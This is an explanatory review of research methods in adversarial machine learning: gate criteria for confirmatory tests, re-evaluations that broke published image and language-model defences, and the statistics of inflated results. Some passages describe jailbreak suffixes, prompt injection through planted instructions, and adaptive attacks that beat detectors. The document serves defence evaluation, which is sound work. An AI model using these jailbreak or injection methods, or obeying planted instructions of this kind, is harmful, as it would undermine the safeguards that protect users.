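# Criteria for moving adversarial machine-learning research from exploration to confirmatory evaluation

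## What separates exploratory from confirmatory work on attacks and defences?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attack makes a learned system fail or reveal information by altering its inputs, its training data or the queries put to it. A defence changes or adds to the system and is meant to make attacks fail. In its taxonomy of the field, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Most of what is known rests on experiment, because widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that much of cryptography relies on. NIST notes that engineers adopt many defences because the defences appear to work.

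Experiments on attacks and defences usually begin as exploration. A researcher tries many variants and keeps the promising ones. Some of these then merit a confirmatory test, with rules that the researcher fixes beforehand. A gate criterion is a condition that an exploratory result must meet before it goes to that test.

### Attacks, defences and the counting of success

An attacker can alter an image of a stop sign so that a classifier reports a speed limit sign, a failure that NIST lists among the well-known cases. Whether this breaks a given defence depends on the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. For images, the threat model often limits the change to each pixel to a small amount, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the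 defence itself. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim of security or any experiment trivially could.

Suppose the classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and an attack finds harmful changes within ε for 50 of those 95. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, is then 45%. That figure depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. What researchers would like to know is the worst case, which Carlini and colleagues write as

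$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, *x′* is an altered version of *x*, *D* is the distance between the two, and *L* is the loss, which grows with the error. The outer average is easy to estimate from a few hundred inputs. The inner maximum is usually intractable, so an attack can only search for it, and a weak search overestimates robust accuracy. Certified robustness is instead the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer.

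Attacks on language models usually target the model's refusal to help with something harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who adds "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" to a harmful request. If the model then complies, the attacker has achieved a jailbreak. Here there is no correct label to check the response against, so a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether the response counts as a jailbreak.

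The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge calls successful. An attacker who tries ten phrasings of each of 100 requests, and succeeds with exactly one phrasing for 60 of them, has a success rate of 60% by goal but 6% by attempt.

Chance enters nearly all of these numbers. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run of training, attack or text generation, and another seed may give another result. (Some work on jailbreaks, including *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), uses "seed" for the unaltered starting prompt, which is a different thing.)

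### Two modes of research

In exploratory research, hypotheses, variants and analyses may change as results come in. A confirmatory evaluation tests a stated hypothesis, with the design, data and analysis fixed before anyone sees the results. The distinction is familiar in medicine and psychology. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies it to research on computational methods, using a comparison table adapted from preclinical medicine.

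| Feature | Exploratory research | Confirmatory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When the researcher states the hypothesis | During or after the experiments, perhaps never precisely | Before the experiments, in testable form |
| Which data the researcher may use | Any | Data other than those that suggested the hypothesis, often new |
| How much freedom the analyst keeps | A lot, on purpose | Little: a protocol fixes design and analysis |
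| Aim | To find what might work | To weed out false positives |

A researcher looking for a better jailbreak might try thirty suffixes on the same 100 requests, rewrite the judge's instructions twice, and find that suffix 17 succeeds on 70 requests where the old method succeeds on 55. This flexibility is useful in exploratory work, where missing a good suffix is worse than a false alarm. A confirmatory evaluation would start with the claim that suffix 17 succeeds on more requests than the old method, for a specified kind of model and request. It would test that claim with a fixed judge, on requests that none of the thirty suffixes had been tried on. Suffix 17's success rate might well fall below 70%, because the best of thirty scores is usually partly due to luck.

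A significance test on the 70 and the 55 would not turn her month of searching into a confirmatory study. Lange and colleagues make the general point that whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory depends on how the researcher arrived at the comparison, and that either kind can use statistical methods. They also ask for the same transparency and computational reproducibility in both.

Exploration can also be systematic. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, compare it to an Arctic expedition, which needs a plan and supplies. In their view, good exploration maps an unknown space systematically and reports the uninteresting regions too. For the jailbreak researcher, that would mean recording the twenty-nine losing suffixes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes this kind of history in its template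 for study plans.

### What published studies do

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most empirical machine-learning research is exploratory, although researchers present it and readers take it as confirmatory. Their main reason is that most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods. Researchers introducing a method know it better than its competitors, choose the datasets, and are more likely to get published if their method performs best. Herrmann and colleagues cite a benchmark of survival-prediction methods in which changing the datasets, the metric and the way of averaging could give almost any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank. They also collect cases where later studies failed to reproduce reported gains. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*,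 had described a common form of the problem, in which a researcher tries various ideas on a benchmark and publishes only the most promising.

The argument so far rests on examples, which don't show how common the practice is. Lange and colleagues provide some evidence of its frequency, though in biostatistics. They worked backwards from the latest 2023 issues of *Biometrical Journal* and *Statistics in Medicine* until each had yielded at least 50 articles that studied how methods behave on simulated or real data. This gave 115 articles out of 122.

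No author in the 115 articles called any part of their research "exploratory" or "confirmatory". One article stated explicit hypotheses, but Lange and colleagues did not count it as confirmatory, partly because its authors had proposed some of the methods being tested. In 106 articles (92%), at least one of the methods evaluated was introduced in the same article, and the other nine evaluated only existing methods. Many authors wrote that their results were "as expected", which suggests that they had predictions but never wrote them down.

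Missing labels do not prove that a study was exploratory, and both journals ask for new methodology, which inflates the 92%. Lange and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure how far exploration predominates. They rely more on the argument that the first evaluation of a new method can rarely be confirmatory, because nobody yet has the evidence needed to plan a proper test, the inventors are not neutral, and the evaluation often reuses the data that guided the invention.

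That last reason applies almost unchanged to attacks and defences. A designer who adjusts a defence until a certain attack fails, and then reports that the attack fails, has used the test to design the defence. The survey does not cover adversarial machine learning, but Carlini and colleagues complained in 2019 that other researchers soon found that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely.

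Some researchers have begun to separate exploratory from confirmatory work. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), guidance from a network of researchers who study how to select and configure algorithms, recommends drawing the distinction early in a project. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of learned representations of fluids, labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, the researchers recorded their hypotheses before the first run and reported where they later departed from them.

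### Can the two modes be separated at all?

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the distinction deserves this much weight. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, call it misguided. They blame psychology's replication failures on theories so flexible that they can explain anything. They propose criticising theories by argument, and they think the popular methodological reforms miss the real problem.

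Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it already served as a reason for proposing it. But they argue that the date of the hypothesis is a poor guide to whether this happened. A researcher may draw a hypothesis from one result and check it against a second, independent result in the same data. Or she may see a result first and then derive the hypothesis from older theory, without using the result. Readers should therefore pay more attention to the reasoning than to its timing. Rubin and Donkin conclude only that particular exploratory tests can be more convincing than particular confirmatory ones.

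This argument is good, but it helps little in the most common case in attack research. The only reason to believe that suffix 17 is the best of thirty is its score, so under Rubin and Donkin's own rule, the score cannot also confirm that belief. This would be different if the researcher had a theory of why the suffix worked that also made predictions about other suffixes in her logs.

Lange and colleagues concede much of Szollosi and Donkin's practical point, though without answering them by name. They place research on a continuum between two idealised ends, "pure" exploration and "strict" confirmation. Herrmann and colleagues describe the same continuum and cite Szollosi and Donkin among their sources for it. One of Lange and colleagues' examples is a benchmark of survival predictions from cancer data, on which some of them had worked. The team fixed the question, datasets and methods in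 advance but had to make further design choices along the way, and a follow-up study found that such choices could change the results considerably. Lange and colleagues class the benchmark as "rough" confirmatory work, somewhere between the two ends.

They answer the worry that a field without strong theory is not ready for confirmation by pointing to phase III clinical trials. These large, late trials of a treatment are plainly confirmatory. They often lack strong theory, but they build on a series of earlier, more exploratory phases. Gate criteria belong to the same staged approach, and they can be useful even if nobody can draw a sharp line between exploratory and confirmatory work.

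### Which claims need the criteria

The claim that no attack within the threat model can succeed against a defence is universal, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". One verified success refutes the claim, regardless of how many attempts failed first or whether anyone predicted the success. Multiple seeds and baselines would add nothing to the refutation. An entirely exploratory search can therefore end in a conclusive result.

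An attack counts as verified only if it defeats the complete defence, the judge is right about that case, and the attacker stays within the threat model. Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the L2 norm (straight-line distance between two images). An adversarial image whose change exceeds this limit but is small by some other measure may be instructive, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

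The same logic applies to some numerical claims. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy for one fixed model on 1,000 images, and an attacker produces allowed alterations that fool the model on 700 of them. Robust accuracy on that set is then at most 30%, and anyone can verify this by checking the images one by one. Random seeds become relevant if the attacker also claims that the training method produces weak models, because that claim covers training runs nobody has observed.

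Claiming that one method beats another nearly always means generalizing beyond the observed runs. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak with a success rate of 0.65 on some system, against 0.40 for a competitor. Saying that 0.65 is the larger number describes the results, but concluding that the new jailbreak is superior is an inference, like going from three-year survival in a clinical trial to the treatment of future patients. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly argues that readers should treat a difference as descriptive without details of the test requests and of the variation across repeated complete runs.

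A claim that a defence resists a whole class of attacks is harder still to support. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A deliberate attack is far more likely to find it, but an attack that finds nothing may have been too weak. Proofs remove this doubt only for the specific inputs they cover. So a claim of resistance needs evidence about the strength of the attacks, in addition to the evidence needed to compare methods.

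Adversarial machine learning has no agreed list of gate criteria. The nearest thing is the checklist that Carlini and colleagues drew up for evaluations of defences, and they describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it blindly. Some of the strongest defences of the time did not tick every box. The likely candidates come from several strands of work:

- stability across random seeds
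- a matched baseline, meaning a comparison that differs from the new method only in the component under test, with equal budget, data, tuning and judge
- a valid measure of success
- sufficiently strong attacks, including adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence
- gains that hold across subgroups, parts of the test set such as languages or harm categories that the researcher defines beforehand

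## What harm have premature claims done?

Researchers have often published a defence as robust, only for someone else to break it, in one case within two months. Most of the systematic evidence comes from three re-evaluations. In each, a team attacked a group of published defences harder than their designers had and reported how much robustness was left.

### Three re-evaluations

The two older cases are now historical, since they concern image classifiers from 2018 to 2020. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the defences whose designers claimed high robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for a seventh. Three of the lowest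 figures are for the new component alone, without the adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) that its designers had suggested adding. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47%, and its designers' claims held up.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They wanted each one to illustrate a distinct idea, and they reported on every defence they had initially selected. Testing habits had improved in the meantime. According to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, the designers of all but three had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Tramèr's team still got past all thirteen. For five of them, robust accuracy changed as follows (the size of the allowed change differs between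 rows):

| Defence | Reported by its designers | Left after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | 5% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup Inference accounts for only 1.4 percentage points of the 43.9%, because the baseline model without it reached 42.5%. Most of the thirteen defenses added no robustness over a baseline. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

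Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They picked twelve defences that cover a wide range of techniques, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or e-mail that the model reads on a user's behalf. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Measured as the share of attack goals achieved, Nasr's team's success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. For PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors they tried, it was still 71%. The team kept to each defence's original test procedure, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences. They also checked by hand that the attacks had not merely fooled the judge.

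These samples don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because nobody drew them at random. Athalye's nine come closest to a census, but they cover only one conference in one year and exclude two defences that came with proofs. The later teams chose defences for variety. The samples could understate the general failure rate, since papers at top conferences may be better than average, or overstate it, since researchers have reason to attack defences that look weak and failed attacks are hard to publish.

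Some defences have also held up. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary attacks on another defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 2.6%. This result is preliminary (n = 3), and the adaptive attacks may simply have been weak, since they did worse than the ordinary ones.

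### The Sabre case

The case of Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, shows in detail what can follow a premature claim. The fullest account is *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* by Carlini (2024), the researcher who broke Sabre. It includes a reply from Sabre's designers.

Sabre cleans up an input before passing it to the classifier. Its designers claimed it was three times as robust as the state of the art. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they reported that the best attacks succeeded on 11% of images instead of 29%. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer-security conferences, accepted the paper for 2024, although some of the accuracies it reports are mathematically impossible.

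Carlini found an error in the evaluation code. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make an error most likely. One line of the code had replaced Sabre's gradient with a much poorer estimate, which weakened the attacks. With that line corrected, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The designers acknowledged this and released a second version that rounded the pixel values first. The paper had never mentioned rounding, but the designers told Carlini that they had always intended it and had left it out as an unimportant detail. The rounding code also had a bug. After another one-line change, attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model that Carlini had to train himself. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, attacks succeeded on 21% of images. Earlier researchers had reported 13% for rounding alone, so the rest of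 Sabre appeared to weaken the defense.

The designers answered that this version was still incomplete for CIFAR-10. Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that six e-mails in six weeks and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs failed to produce the missing code. He went public on 6 May 2024.

A third version arrived in late May, with changes to about 300 lines. It appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90%, which Carlini reduced to 0% the same day. The fourth version, on 4 June, dropped rounding. The designers now said that this was the code behind the original experiments, although they had earlier insisted that rounding was a necessary part of the defence. The code did not reproduce the published accuracy of 93% under their own attack, scoring 100% instead. Under Carlini's attack it scored 4%, worse than random guessing among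 ten classes.

In their reply, which predates the later versions, the designers explained that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each input. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. This may well have been an honest misunderstanding. But the paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, and no experiment in it had tested that in the usual sense of the term. (The private correspondence is known only from Carlini's side.)

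### Who bears the cost

The literature is far too large for anyone to check it all this way. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. A group at Waseda University has continued the list with an automatic classifier and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. These totals include attacks and other work as well as defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of preprints for *AutoAdvExBench* and found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. They reported that later work had shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective. Independent researchers have probably never seriously attacked most of the rest.

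No one has measured how much research was wasted on extending ideas that never worked. The indirect evidence is that the same failure kept recurring. Carlini wrote in 2020 that the thirteen defences had failed in basically the same way as those of 2018. One of the thirteen, ME-Net, appeared in December 2019 and was broken in February 2020. Sabre, which processes its inputs in a similar way, failed for similar reasons four years later. Building on a bad defence can also make a model less robust. When the designers of ME-Net combined it with adversarial training, the resulting model was less robust than one with adversarial training alone, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same for k-Winners Take All.

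False claims are probably not the main reason for the field's slow progress overall. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off after about nine thousand papers. One explanation he offered was that the problem may be too hard.

Premature claims can give later work the wrong baselines. Mixup Inference was published with a robust accuracy of 57%, which fell to 43.9% on re-evaluation. A sound new method that reached 50% under the same conditions would look like a failure against the published figure, although it would beat the corrected one. Such figures can stay in use long after they have been refuted. The Sabre paper used ME-Net as a baseline without mentioning that it had been broken, although Sabre's designers knew this. They defended the choice by saying that ME-Net scores well when evaluated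 as in its own paper.

Inflated results may also keep modest ones from being published. In 2020, Carlini had the impression that reviewers expected a defence to work under every threat model with very high accuracy, and that they rejected good papers that claimed less. This is one experienced researcher's view, and no one seems to have counted the rejections.

**Work for those who re-evaluate.** Breaking the thirteen defences took four researchers two months. Often the code does not run. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers with public code and got the defences from 46 of them working after a few hours' effort per paper. It stresses that this does not make the other papers wrong, since outdated software libraries were a common cause. Academics also rarely count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, which is why published attacks tend to come in batches of eight to thirteen.

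The human effort needed to disprove claims about defences is probably falling. The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, broke 30% of the real-world defences in the benchmark without human help, and today's models are much stronger.

**False security for users.** The image defences probably did users little harm, since Tramèr's team knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen. Protections for artists may have done more harm. *Glaze* (2023) presented a tool that makes small changes to an artwork so that an image generator trained on it fails to copy the artist's style. Artists surveyed by the Glaze team found that it worked. NightShade, a related tool, alters images so that they "poison" a model trained on them. By June 2025 people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's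 *Light in the darkness* (2025).

By then there was evidence against Glaze. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested it at its highest setting, together with two similar tools, and concluded that such tools cannot reliably protect artists. *LightShed*, a method introduced in 2025, identified 99.98% of NightShade images without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the protection. It also worked against Glaze. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (2025), the LightShed team said that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection".

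Unlike a company that can replace a broken filter, an artist cannot recall a picture that someone has already copied. An artist who posted work online because it seemed protected is therefore worse off than one who had no tool and kept it private. The number of artists who did this is unknown, because the download figure shows only how widely the tools spread. The protections may still stop careless copiers. Nasr's team similarly think that prompt-injection detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks beat Google's Model Armor, a commercial detector, more than 90% of the time.

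### Are false claims harder to catch in language models?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and what an attacker may type has no natural limit. This leaves designers with little to prove theorems about or train against systematically. Automated search over text also works poorly, so the strongest attacks often come from people. Evaluators depend on error-prone judges and on commercial models that companies update without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

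If they are right, premature claims about language models will also survive longer. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he thought nobody could do this for a language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* has since shown that claims about language-model defences can be refuted, but doing so took a lot of work. Besides using several kinds of automated attack, the team ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

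The position paper also considers objections to its thesis. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando's team accept that this may be true of average attacks, but they see barely any improvement against the worst case. That concession makes their title too strong, but it doesn't weaken their point about evaluation, because claims of robustness are usually about the worst case.

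### The case for publishing early

Many researchers would say that broken defences are a normal part of security research, and Carlini, despite his complaints, agrees that most defences get broken. Failures can be instructive. Athalye and colleagues studied the defences of 2018 and identified a common cause of false robustness and a set of warning signs for it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks a published jailbreak defence, then builds a replacement and tests it against adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team also say that some of the techniques they defeated might improve robustness in another form, and ME-Net did retain 15%.

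Early release also lets other people test the work. Outsiders could check Sabre because its code was public, and all thirteen design teams of 2020 shared theirs. The Glaze team kept its software closed and declined to give the 2024 testers a version with adjustable settings. Because Glaze had millions of downloads, earlier and more open testing would have served artists better.

But broken defences teach researchers less when the same failures recur. Carlini saw nothing deep to learn from how the thirteen defences broke, and nothing new in the third break of Sabre. The argument for early publication supports releasing ideas and code, which a researcher can do without claiming that the defence is robust. Most of the harm came from claims of robustness. An artist is less likely to trust a tool described as an untested idea, and later researchers have less reason to make beating its score their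 goal.

Stronger claims are easier to publish. Carlini pointed out in 2020 that a designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has only a negative result to submit.

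## How far do entry criteria reduce false claims, and what do they cost?

Gate criteria, the entry conditions for a confirmatory evaluation, can greatly reduce the share of false claims if the confirmatory test uses new data, but each added criterion may also exclude methods that work. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of both effects. Direct evidence is more limited, and much of it comes from biology.

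### Why the best result usually shrinks

Suppose a researcher tries twenty variants of a defence and none of them does any good. For each one she measures the gain in robust accuracy over the undefended model, with a chance error whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. (Random seeds are one source of such errors.) A single useless variant would show a gain of 0.5 points or more about 5% of the time. But she looks at the best of twenty, and the chance that at least one of them reaches 0.5 points is about 62%. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.867 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best result is

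$$0.3 \times 1.867 \approx 0.56 \text{ points}$$

If the researcher retests the winner on new data, the errors from the first test don't carry over, and the expected gain is zero. This loss of the apparent gain is called the winner's curse. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), researchers have documented it in auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil. The paper finds the same effect in rankings of language models.

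When the variants truly differ, the winner's measured gain still shrinks in the second round, but not to zero. Suppose the true gains of the twenty variants also scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. True differences then account for half of the variance in the scores, so the winner keeps half of its lead on average, scoring about 0.79 points in the first round and 0.40 in the second.

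The calculated inflation grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.25 points for three to 0.67 for fifty. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) observed this growth with two systems constructed to be equally good. Choosing one system's best variant and reporting its score on the same data inflated that score by 1.5 points with three variants and by 4.0 with fifty, almost exactly the predicted ratio. Choosing the variant on some test items and scoring it on others kept the error within 0.4 points.

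The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't. If all twenty variants are tested on the same 1,000 images and those images happen to be easy, every score rises together and no variant gains on the others. Only errors that differ between variants can put one ahead by luck. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that picking the best algorithm by its test score raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.013 across 2,047 datasets. AUC measures ranking accuracy and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Adding more algorithms made no detectable difference because their errors were so similar. Twenty near-copies of one defence may therefore inflate the best score by much less than 0.56 points.

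Selection bias matters most when the gains are small and the test is short. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the bias builds up while several candidates are still close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. It matters little for an attack that raises the success rate from 10% to 90% on hundreds of requests, but many published gains are far smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined a tool that chooses and tunes models automatically and had reported the best of many scores on the test set. The tool's median winning margin was 0.77 accuracy points. The estimated upper bound on the inflation was 1.3 points, and 63% of the wins were smaller than the median estimate.

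### Choices that never reach the paper

A researcher who tries four settings of one attack on five subsets of the requests has twenty results to choose from. She may not think of them as twenty variants, and the paper may describe only one attack and one test. The designer of a defence can make the same kind of choice by settling on the attack settings that the defence withstands best. Neither has to be dishonest, since each choice may seem reasonable at the time, especially once the result looks right.

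Some of these choices change results far more than chance does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that sampling more replies raises the success rate of any jailbreak if one success per goal is enough.

The stopping point is another hidden choice. A researcher who tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has a false-positive rate of about 14%. A similar mistake in model training is to use test-set performance to decide when to stop. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that this inflated the score on 76% of its datasets, though by only 0.008 AUC on average.

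How much published results shrink when someone repeats the work varies widely between fields. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* repeated experiments from 23 papers, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* reports that 36% of replications in a large psychology project, and 61% in a smaller economics one, found a significant effect in the original direction. But *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found no average shrinkage.

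The best evidence in this field against a general inflation of published attack success rates is *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which used coding agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from their papers. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with 16 higher and 14 lower, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the rebuilt attacks had better retry procedures than the originals. A rerun on the original requests would also preserve any luck that came from those requests.

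### What share of positive results is true?

Shrinkage concerns the size of a gain. Whether there is any gain at all depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of tested ideas that really work; the power *p*, which is the chance that a test passes an idea that works; and the false-positive rate *f*, which is the chance that it passes one that doesn't. The share of positive results that are true is

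$$\frac{b\,p}{b\,p + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are effective. An exploratory screen that passes 80% of effective ideas and 20% of ineffective ones leaves, on average, 8 effective and 18 ineffective ideas. If an independent confirmatory test then passes 80% of the remaining effective ideas and 5% of the ineffective ones, 6.4 effective and 0.9 ineffective ideas remain. The table compares this two-stage policy with two simpler ones.

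| Policy | True positives | False positives | Share true | Confirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish whatever passes the screen | 8 | 18 | 31% | 0 |
| Test all 100 ideas without a screen | 8 | 4.5 | 64% | 100 |
| Screen, then test the survivors | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% | 26 |

The screen is poor evidence by itself, but it makes the confirmatory test more reliable by changing which ideas reach it. It also avoids 74 of the 100 confirmatory tests, so it saves resources overall whenever screening an idea takes less than 74% of the resources needed to test it. However, it rejects 1.6 effective ideas that the test would have found.

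These figures depend heavily on the base rate. If only one idea in 100 worked, 39% of the positive results from the same two stages would be true, compared with 98% if half the ideas worked. Nobody knows the base rate for new attacks or defences. Tramèr's team re-evaluated thirteen published defences and found that most added no robustness over a baseline, which suggests that the base rate can be low, although those defences were not a random sample.

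The figures also depend on the second test being independent. If it reuses the screen's requests, false results can pass again because of the same lucky requests. If half of the 18 do, the share of true results falls from 88% to 42%, with everything else unchanged. Keeping test data unseen therefore matters a lot, and it is harder when an attacker adapts.

Many groups working on one popular idea can cause the same problem even if each runs only one test. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* calculates how likely a finding is to be true when at least one of many studies is positive. For most base rates it considers, going from ten studies to fifty roughly halves that probability, but several positive studies out of ten raise it substantially.

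One real screen did much worse than a 20% pass rate for null ideas. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* compared 152 pairs of mouse groups in three laboratories. It counted 53 differences as replicable because they held up in an analysis of all three laboratories together. The original single-laboratory studies had found 46 of those 53, but they had also reported 59 differences that did not replicate, so the pass rate was 87% for the replicable effects and 60% for the rest.

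More mice would not have helped, because a larger sample only measures each laboratory's peculiarities more precisely. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, using simulations based on 440 preclinical studies. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised by up to 42 percentage points the chance that the estimated range contained the true effect. In jailbreak research, the nearest equivalent of a laboratory is probably one target model with one judge, and testing more requests with that pair will not reveal that the judge is wrong.

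### The price of several checks

Screening with one criterion loses a few good ideas. Losses multiply when a result has to meet several. If five independent checks each pass a real effect 90% of the time, the chance that it passes all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

After a confirmatory test with 80% power, only 47% of the real effects remain. For the five checks together to pass 90% of real effects, each would have to pass about 98%.

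Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how well the checks stop null ideas. Suppose each check lets through half of the null ideas, so that about 3% pass all five. Of the original 100 ideas, the checks and the confirmatory test together leave about 4.7 true positives and 0.14 false ones, compared with 6.4 and 0.9 under the single screen. The stricter policy loses 1.7 working ideas to avoid roughly 0.8 false claims. That is worthwhile for a defence that hospitals will rely on, but not when the next step is only another cheap experiment.

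The 59% figure is probably too pessimistic for the criteria in adversarial machine learning. Real checks overlap, so a good method that passes one is more likely to pass the next. Null methods that slip through one check are also more likely to slip through another. Some of the criteria also don't depend on luck, since a researcher can give the baseline the same tuning budget or replace a faulty judge, then measure again. The multiplication applies mainly to noisy outcomes, such as whether a gain appears with every seed and in every subgroup. A rule that demands a significant gain in each of ten languages will reject nearly every real improvement.

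Strict entry criteria have a less obvious effect on the results that pass. Preclinical biology is a natural place to look for evidence, since its researchers regularly decide whether a result in animals justifies a trial in humans. Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, urged the field to separate these two kinds of research. Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, simulated the decision whether to proceed to a human trial 400,000 times under each of 648 combinations of conditions. They varied the true effects in both species, the differences between studies, and the number and size of the animal studies.

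Under the strictest of three entry rules, a treatment went on to a human study only if the pooled animal studies showed a statistically significant benefit. Under the lenient rule, any estimated benefit was enough, and under the third, every treatment went forward. The stricter the rule, the more the surviving animal results overstated the true effect, because a weak effect can pass a strict rule only when chance has made it look strong.

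The tutorial *Data Analysis Planning and Reporting for Confirmatory Multi‐Lab Preclinical Trials* warns that a follow-up study will be too small if its planners use the exploratory effect without adjusting it. If a researcher sizes a test to have 80% power for the gain she observed, but the true gain is half that, the actual power is about 29%, and she would need four times as much data to reach 80%. It is safer to size the test for the smallest gain worth having.

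Huang and colleagues also found that the weaker of the two studies limits the whole process. When effects were small and each group had ten animals, most of their measures of success missed real effects more often than two well-powered studies would have. The equivalent in machine learning is an exploratory experiment with so few runs that results pass a strict entry criterion mostly by luck.

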